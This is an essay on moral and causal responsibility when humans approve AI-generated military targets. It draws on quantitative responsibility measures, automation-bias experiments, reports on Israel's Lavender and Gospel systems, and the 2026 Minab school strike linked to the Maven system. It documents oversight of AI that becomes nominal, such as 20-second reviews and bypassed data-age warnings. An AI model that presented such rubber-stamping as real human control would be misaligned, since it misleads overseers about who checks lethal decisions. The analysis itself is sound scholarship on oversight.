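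Their measure uses entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about something. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the machine's output and Z the action that follows. The human's causal responsibility is

H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

The human's score is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the machine's output, divided by the uncertainty before we know it. The score ranges from 0, when we can predict the action exactly from the output, to 1, when the output doesn't help us predict it at all.

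Suppose a program recommends striking half of the objects it examines and sparing the other half, and an approver reverses 5 per cent of its recommendations at random. Forces still strike half of the objects, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the action with 95 per cent confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is

−(0.05 × log₂ 0.05) − (0.95 × log₂ 0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

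The approver therefore scores about 0.29. Other rates of reversal give these scores:

| Share of recommendations reversed at random | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 per cent | 0.08 |
| 5 per cent | 0.29 |
| 10 per cent | 0.47 |
| 50 per cent | 1 |
| All | 0 |

The score differs from the share of decisions that the human changed. As that share grows from zero, the score rises quickly at first, because even a few unpredictable reversals create much uncertainty. An approver who reverses everything scores 0, because the program's output still determines what happens.

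Douer and Meyer apply the measure to an imaginary weapon that finds and classifies objects but leaves the decision to an operator. They assume that the operator and the program observe unrelated features of each object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature, and that the operator combines the two kinds of evidence as well as possible. They vary how well each can tell targets from other objects. When the program's ability is more than double the operator's, the operator's score is below 20 per cent, and when it is more than triple, the score is close to 0. If the two are equally good, the operator scores between 40 and 60 per cent. If they are equally bad, the score is between 60 and 80 per cent, because the operator has little reason to rely on a poor program.

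The model ignores time, so it gives operators in the loop and on the loop the same scores. Its other assumptions are generous to the operator, including the assumption that the operator has evidence unrelated to the program's. A commander who reads a target folder that the program helped to fill doesn't have such evidence, and one who sees only the program's recommendation has no other evidence.

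Disagreement about values can raise the score. An operator who thinks false alarms are much more serious than the program's designers did has reason to overrule the program often, even if the program is better at telling objects apart.

### Measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions in a laboratory. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory quality inspectors. On each trial, they saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of mostly short rectangles (intact items) or mostly long ones (defective items). A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item. The students gained one point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

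Douer and Meyer varied how much the two groups of rectangles overlapped, which made the task easy for half of the students and hard for the other half. Students with the hard task could be right only about 69 per cent of the time by eye. Every student did 100 trials with a poor system, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and 100 with a good one, which was right 87 per cent of the time. Afterwards they answered questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have managed without it. The researchers combined the answers into a score for felt responsibility.

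| Student's task | System | Predicted | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model's prediction was least accurate for students with the hard task and the good system. They should have followed the system nearly always, but they often relied on their own judgement and did worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the coloured square. Their decisions made more difference than the model predicted, and much of that difference was for the worse. A regulator could therefore raise approvers' scores by encouraging them to overrule a system that performs better than they do.

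In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task. With the good system, their predicted score was again 12 per cent and their measured score 43 per cent. They also used a version that caught almost every defective item but wrongly flagged 65 per cent of the intact ones. With this version, the predicted score rose to 73 per cent and the measured score to 85 per cent, because a red square now meant little and the students had to sort the flagged items themselves. A targeting program set to miss as few targets as possible might leave its approver with similar work, which would require some independent evidence and enough time to use it.

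Across the six conditions in the two experiments, average measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98 with the predictions and 0.94 with felt responsibility. So the students had a fairly good sense of when their contributions mattered, although correlations between six averages are little evidence of how well any individual could judge. The students' opinion of how good the system was influenced how responsible they felt more than their actual contribution did.

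"Felt responsibility" here means a sense of having contributed, and wrong answers about the rectangles harmed nobody. Commanders might feel differently about a strike. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) observes that many organisations have too few people in a particular role for such surveys, so it would be difficult to find out.

Douer and Meyer also recall an example from the debate on autonomous weapons. An operator sits in a closed room and presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on. The operator is in the loop, since the weapon cannot fire without the button press, but has no information besides the light and so contributes nothing to the decision.

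### Random reversals and careful agreement

The measure sometimes gives credit for the wrong things. An approver who reverses 5 per cent of recommendations by rolling a twenty-sided die scores 0.29, the same as a colleague who reverses 5 per cent because drone footage shows children in the building. An approver who tosses a coin for every strike scores 1, the highest possible, without looking at any evidence.

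Careful agreement has the opposite problem. Suppose one officer spends an hour on each of twenty recommendations, finds them all sound and approves them. Another approves twenty without opening the files. Both score 0, although the first officer would have stopped a bad strike and the second would not. Over thousands of cases their scores would probably differ, because no program is always right and the careful officer would eventually reverse something. A score of 0 over a long period is therefore a reason to suspect that nobody is checking, but over twenty cases it shows very little.

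Douer and Meyer avoid the die-roller in their predictions by assuming a rational human who bases reversals on evidence. The measured score can't exclude the die-roller, because it uses only what people did. It also can't be calculated for a single strike, because one observation doesn't show a pattern.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human, and the second estimates how reasonable the decision was, given everything the human knew. In the paper's worked example, a system flags an item as a real signal and the person ignores the alert. The chance that the item is real is 72 per cent judging by the alert alone, 1 per cent judging by the person's own observation alone, and 8 per cent when the two are combined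 properly. The person supplied 79 per cent of the information by the first measure, and the second rates the decision as entirely reasonable even though the alert turned out to be correct.

These measures can distinguish the two officers. The one who never opened the files scores 0 for information, having added none of their own, while the one who looked and found evidence exactly as strong as the program's scores 0.5. The die-roller who reverses a well-supported recommendation scores low for reasonableness. But to assign these scores, an investigator needs more than a signature, because they have to know what each person saw.

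The reasonableness measure also needs numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be, so somebody must decide how many points to deduct for killing a civilian. The choice of units also affects the score. In one near-tie that Douer and Meyer describe, the slightly worse option scores 78 per cent. Multiplying every payoff by ten would leave the person's preferences unchanged but lower that score to about 9 per cent. The measure is therefore more reliable for identifying the better choice than for grading how bad the other one was.

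### Difference made and blame

These tools can settle several arguments about the warehouse. If the commander's approval was required, it was a cause of the strike, however many other people signed, because refusing would have stopped it. The second premise is therefore true of any required approval in one sense, but it can be false in another if having an approver never changes what the pipeline does. A record of the commander's decisions over a year could show whether they ever departed from the program's recommendations.

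Neither finding establishes blame. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) separates causation from legal responsibility and liability, and causation is only one element of a crime. The analyst who misread the lorries and the pilot who dropped the bomb may both have a degree of 1, but the pilot may have had no way of discovering the mistake.

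Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame" as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected to have, given their beliefs before they acted. In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots at a prisoner, who dies. Only one marksman has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

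The calculation depends on whose beliefs we use. In another example from the paper, a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure prescribes it to a patient who has the condition, and the patient dies. Using the doctor's actual beliefs, the degree of blame is 0. If the danger was well documented, a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure, and with those beliefs the degree is high. The formula can't determine which beliefs to use. In the commander's case, the same dispute would be about whether the thin evidence on the lorries should have prompted a request for vetting.

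Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and they acknowledge that moral judgments need both. President Truman was in part responsible and to blame, in their technical senses, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but deciding whether dropping the bombs was morally wrong requires comparing it with what else he could have done. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) partly accounts for alternatives. Its formula for blameworthiness depends on what each party could know and adjusts for the expected cost of reaching the decision differently. A commander who could have checked the warehouse with one phone call would be more blameworthy than one who would have needed a week of drone flights.

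The public may not reason in any of these ways. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a person who follows an AI's instructions to make money by hacking bank accounts. The participants judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI, and more to blame. That person knew what hacking a bank involves. Someone who approves a strike on a "missile store" on a program's advice may not know that the building is full of flour, but could still get most of the blame for being the last human to act.

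## What the person who approves can know and refuse

The commander's approval helped cause the strike on the warehouse, but blame also requires knowledge and freedom to choose. The third premise of the argument for human approval is that the approver can know enough to judge, and the fourth is that the approver can refuse. Both premises can be false even when an officer has full authority over the strike.

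### What an approver needs

Suppose a program labels the warehouse a missile store and attaches a confidence score of 92 per cent. A commander who sees only the label and the score can accept or reject them but cannot judge whether they are accurate.

To do that, the commander would have to know what evidence the label rests on and how old it is. If the latest picture of the lorries dates from three months ago, the program's label may have been correct at the time but may have become wrong since. The sources can also contain mistakes that don't show in the label. If someone mistranslated the intercepted message, a commander who read only the label would probably not notice the error.

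The commander also needs to know the program's error rate in these conditions. A score of 92 per cent indicates the error rate only if somebody has checked that labels with this score are right about 92 times in a hundred, and a rate measured in one place may be wrong for another. Suppose the program recognises 90 per cent of missile stores and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary warehouses.

| Place | Missile stores per 1,000 warehouses | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
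|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military base | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| Commercial port | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The program tells warehouses apart equally well in both places, but its flags deserve much less trust in the port because there are many more ordinary warehouses there that it could flag by mistake. Testing the program by itself would also leave out the people who use it. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) points out that we learn little from current tests about over-reliance in hierarchical settings where people work under time pressure.

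Some of the commander's evidence should come from outside the program, such as a day of drone footage or a report from someone who has been inside the building. A second human opinion may be less independent than it looks. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has spent months reading the program's labels might call the warehouse a missile store even with the program switched off.

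All this is useful only to an approver who has time to look at it and can say no without being punished.

### Following wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the most relevant recent experiment, compared future army officers with civilians. It asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. The 702 civilians, from nine countries, were aged 25 or under with some university education, and had done the same task in 2022.

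On the easier pictures, a careful look was enough to find the right answer. When the AI gave wrong advice about these pictures, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians an estimated 18.2 per cent. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but say they cannot prove it. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the two surveys took place three years apart. In their statistical model, knowing more about AI made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that AI lessons explain the result. The cadets also had no superior waiting for their answers.

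The survey sometimes described the adviser as extensively tested and sometimes as still undergoing tests. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as tested (8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6), while the description made little difference to the civilians. The adviser described as tested was no more accurate in this experiment, though paying attention to testing is sensible. Approvers who rely on such a description depend on whoever wrote it to be accurate.

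The civilians came from a larger study of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). It found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, a tendency that levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an approver too trusting of AI, and so worse at the job.

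*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in simulated decisions to kill. The experiment was a drone mission with 12 rounds. In each round, participants saw eight pictures, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong.

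| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Firing decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants would have done better to ignore the robot. They were somewhat more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the task seriously. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedure and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

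The reversal rates are not directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3 per cent, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed, while the cadets' figure seems to include rounds where the AI repeated a mistake the cadet had already made. The tasks also differed in a way that matters for targeting, since the cadets could compare the wings and tail with a guide, while the drone participants had only their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. An officer who can study the footage is more like the cadets. A commander who reads "missile store" in a brief, and has never seen the lorries, has less information than either group.

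The problem remains even when programs get better. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who hasn't found a wrong label for a year may stop looking, although the next one could be on a school.

### Rejecting good advice

Approvers can also be too suspicious of a system's output. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it and fired on the basis of their own mistaken judgement.

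Researchers call unwarranted distrust of this kind algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. These figures probably overstate it because they count any failure to switch after correct advice. The totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they apparently include rounds where the respondent was right from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

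People may distrust a machine's advice more on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the advice blindly, though people don't always notice what has influenced them. A targeting program rarely gives moral advice. It labels a building a missile store, which sounds like a matter of fact. An officer who would never let a computer decide whether four civilian casualties are acceptable may still accept its description of the target.

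### What helps

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies for rubber-stamping. Reviewers should form their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and the system should show them a range instead of a single figure. Reviewers should give written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Managers should keep the workload low enough for reviewers to think, and someone should audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed.

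Judging first isn't enough on its own. Holbrook's participants chose an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. But judging first does leave a record that investigators can use of what the officer believed before seeing the program's label.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest adapting an idea from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study about planning healthy meals by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Its 199 participants relied less on bad AI suggestions when the design made them think, for instance by requiring them to make their own decision first, than when it only added explanations to the suggestions. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An armed force that asks its officers which screen they prefer may therefore choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

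Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze themselves. For the warehouse, links to the intercepted message and the dated images would make checking easier, but a fluent paragraph on why the building is probably a missile store would not. Such a paragraph might even do harm, because Romeo and Conti warn in a 2025 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

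Showing uncertainty has a similar limit. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that displaying an AI's confidence in each prediction helped people decide when to trust it but did not make their final decisions more accurate. People need something of their own to contribute when the AI's confidence is low. A commander who learns that the program's confidence about the warehouse is only 60 per cent can do little with that unless a drone is free to take another look.

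In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued more broadly that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. The policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a human is supposedly watching. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The experiments support his demand for evidence more clearly than his pessimism about human checking, since the cadets resisted wrong advice most of the time when they had something to check it against.

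### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known reports of approval without real checking come from Gaza. Lavender, the AI system that Abraham investigated, reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. In Fortune's (2024) summary of the findings, people with high scores became potential targets for assassination, and the list at one point held as many as 37,000 names. A separate system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), identified buildings and facilities to bomb. According to The Conversation, an earlier report in +972 Magazine described it as generating targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when people on Lavender's list went home, often to their families.

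Abraham's sources said the army had checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's names, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then approved wide use of the list. Officers did not have to ask why the program had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. They mostly checked that the target was a man. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and doing dozens a day, and claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another source, whom Abraham calls B., recalled that officers were more careful at first and came to rely on the system later.

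The reported figures imply the following:

- 37,000 names × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours of review
- 10 per cent of 37,000 names = 3,700 people wrongly marked

Ten officers working eight hours a day could get through the list in under three days, but they would need eleven weeks if they spent ten minutes on each name.

Checking a target's sex would find few of the mistakes, because a man with the same name as a militant, or with a militant's old phone, would pass. If one in five of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, the check would remove 740 names and leave 2,960 mistakes among the remaining 36,260, lowering the error rate from 10 per cent to about 8.

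These calculations depend on the accuracy of the reports. The figure of 37,000 is a peak, and nobody has shown that officers reviewed every name or that the army attacked everyone on the list. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate. The error rate comes from a sample. If that sample had 300 names, the true number of mistakes could be anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000 because of sampling error alone. It could be higher still if the army later marked people with lower scores than those in the sample.

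Israel disputes the account. The military told CNN that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, GZERO Media reports. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says the computer's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. The military has also described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

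That correction would do more to change who is responsible than to reassure the people on the list. If commanders decided that getting nine names in ten right was good enough, they made the most important judgement once, for thousands of people, before any officer opened a file. An investigator would need the system's logs to settle the dispute. The logs might show how long each file stayed open, what the officer looked at and how many names officers rejected.

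### Time and the power to refuse

Officers can spend longer reviewing each target even when software produces targets quickly. The Conversation has put the Gospel's output at up to 100 targets a day. Half an hour on each would take 50 hours, or seven officers working eight-hour shifts. Giving half an hour to each of Lavender's 37,000 names would occupy a hundred officers for a little over three weeks. A large army can do that if its commanders accept the delay, but they may have reasons not to, since some targets will move or attack first.

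AI could free people for this work or remove them from it. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If some of the people no longer needed had checked targets, someone else must now do that. Retired general David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. In remarks broadcast by the news programme Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days. But AI could be limited to a supporting role, and a human could make every final decision,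 even if that person had no time to check anything.

Members of the US Congress took up this concern on 16 September 2026, less than seven months after the strike on the school in Minab, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). They heard from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Most of the witnesses came from advocacy groups and think tanks, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how long American officers spend on a target. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, has also argued that a human in the loop "is not always a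 meaningful mitigation", because there is little reason to think that people double-checking an AI will catch every mistake.

Even an approver with enough time may find it hard to refuse. One of Abraham's sources described constant pressure from above to produce more targets. Incentives can discourage refusal even without such pressure. If a commander refuses to strike a warehouse and the enemy fires missiles from it the next day, everyone will know whose decision it was. But if the commander approves the strike and the building holds flour, the mistake may never come to light, and the commander can blame the program's label if it does. A form that requires a written reason for refusing but only a click for approving makes refusal harder still.

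Orders can also take the decision away from the approver entirely. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might instruct staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, and they would attribute the resulting errors to senior officers' decisions rather than to the staff's automation bias.

### The moral crumple zone

The person who approves can later become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that in highly automated systems the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

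One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that other people had designed the situations in which those mistakes were likely.

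Experiments partly support this. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made an error, participants put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less. So a human error can draw attention away from a technical one, though observers don't simply blame whichever human is closest. Targeting differs from driving because the public can watch a car crash on video but may never learn what was on an approver's screen.

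An officer who gets 20 seconds for each name, and later faces a court alone, would fit Elish's description well. But a serious reply is that the officer knew there was no time to find out which names were wrong. At an error rate of 10 per cent, someone who approves 50 names in a day has only about a one in 200 chance of approving no wrong ones, so an officer who knows the error rate can't claim to have believed that everyone on the list was a militant. The officer is to blame for knowingly authorising a killing without having checked, and would be even on a day when every name happened to be right.

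The reply succeeds only if the officer realised that the check was inadequate, and people can be wrong about this. When the robot in Holbrook's experiments agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although its agreement was random. An approver who gains confidence in this way may sincerely think that two independent judges have reached the same answer. This may be true of many approvers, especially if their superiors never told them the error rate, but not of the officer who claimed to be a stamp of approval.

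The reply also has more force against senior officers than junior ones. A lieutenant who refuses to approve unchecked names may face punishment and see a colleague approve them an hour later. The colleague's willingness doesn't excuse the lieutenant, for the reasons Thompson gives, but the threat of punishment may lessen the blame. The general who set the pace could have slowed it, added reviewers or raised the score a name needed to get on the list. The lieutenant can be to blame and the general more so, but an inquiry that stops at the lieutenant creates a moral crumple zone.

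A force could make refusal easier by giving approvers a third option besides yes and no. An officer who has run out of time could mark a target "not verified", which would block the strike. A more senior commander would then have to either find someone to check the target or sign a statement that the attack should go ahead without a check. The commander would have to answer for the shortage of time, and the officer would not have to vouch for a target that nobody had checked.

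## Mistaken strikes and the inquiries that followed

The fifth premise of the argument for human approval is that someone else can find out what happened, judge the person and impose consequences. For example, an officer who marks a target "not verified" helps an investigator only if the investigator can obtain the form. The strike in Minab is a hard test of this premise.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military announced an investigation in March. On 26 November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not yet released the findings.

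The public's information comes mainly from satellite images, research by human rights groups, and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Some of these officials may work for organisations under investigation and have a reason to blame another organisation. Even so, their accounts agree on much of what happened.

### A school on a former base

The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. According to *Washington Post* reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the separate entrances date from between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on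 Google Earth by 2017. In 2022, new walls also separated a neighbouring building, now a medical clinic, from its surroundings.

The base stayed in use. It was less than 100 yards from the school, according to Air Force Times. The Associated Press reports that some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local families. All the pupils were civilians, including the officers' children.

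The school could be found through public sources. It had a website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times, which cites a Reuters investigation. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

### The old entry and the analyst's note

American target records still described the building as military. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, passed that description to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that Central Command officers used the agency's outdated data to create the strike coordinates.

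One analyst had noticed the change years earlier, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg investigation that the *Los Angeles Times* also carried and The Decoder summarised in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst recorded the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database. Other staff later reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the entry. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as much as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among the agencies and military staffs.

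The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

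The people choosing targets didn't have the decisive fact, though the analyst did, just as the liaison officer had known about the families sleeping in the offices.

The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, also reports that the images behind the strike were seven years old. That far exceeds the 90 days allowed for damage estimates, but the age of the images may not have been the main problem. Images from about 2019 would postdate the fence, the entrances and the play area, and the analyst spotted the changes in 2019. So the images may well have contained enough evidence to correct the entry, if someone had compared them with older ones. Albergotti's sources similarly say that reviewers who don't compare images from different dates have little reason to doubt an existing label.

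The DIA's priorities also contributed. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy was a top target in this war but had not been a top priority for the agency, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Investigators were also examining that agency's work.

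### Warnings and missing reviewers

In July, CNN cited three sources who said senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", but that the targets went on the strike list anyway (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The alerts were part of the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026). Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

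A warning that an entry is old is much weaker than a warning that a building is a school. If most of the list carried the same warning, commanders may have treated it as routine. But the number of targets also made mistakes more likely. Suppose only one in 500 old entries listed a building that had since become civilian. A commander who approved 1,000 of them unchecked would make two such mistakes on average, with about an 86 per cent chance of making at least one. A commander who checked none of the entries therefore has a poor excuse in saying that he didn't know which were wrong.

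It is harder to judge how much checking was feasible. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which 21 people could cover by working twelve-hour shifts for two days. A full review of the intelligence would take far longer, but half an hour is enough to compare a recent image with an older one and look at an online map. The attackers also chose when the war began, so they had more control over the deadline than a crew under fire.

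Commanders could have requested vetting, the optional check by outside intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder called it unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but no public account shows whether it requested vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to fill posts.

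The military's civilian-harm teams might have found the school, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by 90 per cent, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). These teams help commanders plan strikes and check that targets are military. One office that Hegseth cut, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, had been updating the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told AP that the cuts stopped this work.

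Bryant also said that staff already knew the list was out of date when he worked at the Pentagon, so the problem predated the cuts, which removed some of the people trying to fix it. Nobody can be sure that a full team would have checked one building in Minab before the war, but Bloomberg's later reporting indicates that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site.

### From the list to the missiles

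In March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the Maven Smart System combined data in the campaign, identified the best-placed unit to strike a target, and generated options for the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS says a user can also order the strike in the same program and then monitor its effects.

Maven's part in choosing the school as a target is less certain. Bloomberg reported in September that the school was among the sites the system recommended attacking on the first day. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes this report to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who said that military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work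 on proposed target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

Reports also differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic and used inside Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Both may be describing the same output. If officers approve most points of interest without further work, it makes little practical difference whether they are called targets.

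A person seems to have made the final decision. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and CNN's sources said senior commanders approved the strikes. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the decision. No public account names the officer who approved the strike on this building or describes the file that officer saw.

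Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 that morning, AP reports. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and school staff in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. State media announced school closures at 10.15. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, puts the first missile between about 11.15 and 11.30, with a second soon afterwards. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit there. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes.

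The weapons hit their intended targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used accurate guided munitions, which had not gone astray. Amnesty International (2026) found direct hits on the school and on 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound. The New York Times identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. The mistake was in the choice of building, so a better damage table or a more accurate missile would not have saved the children.

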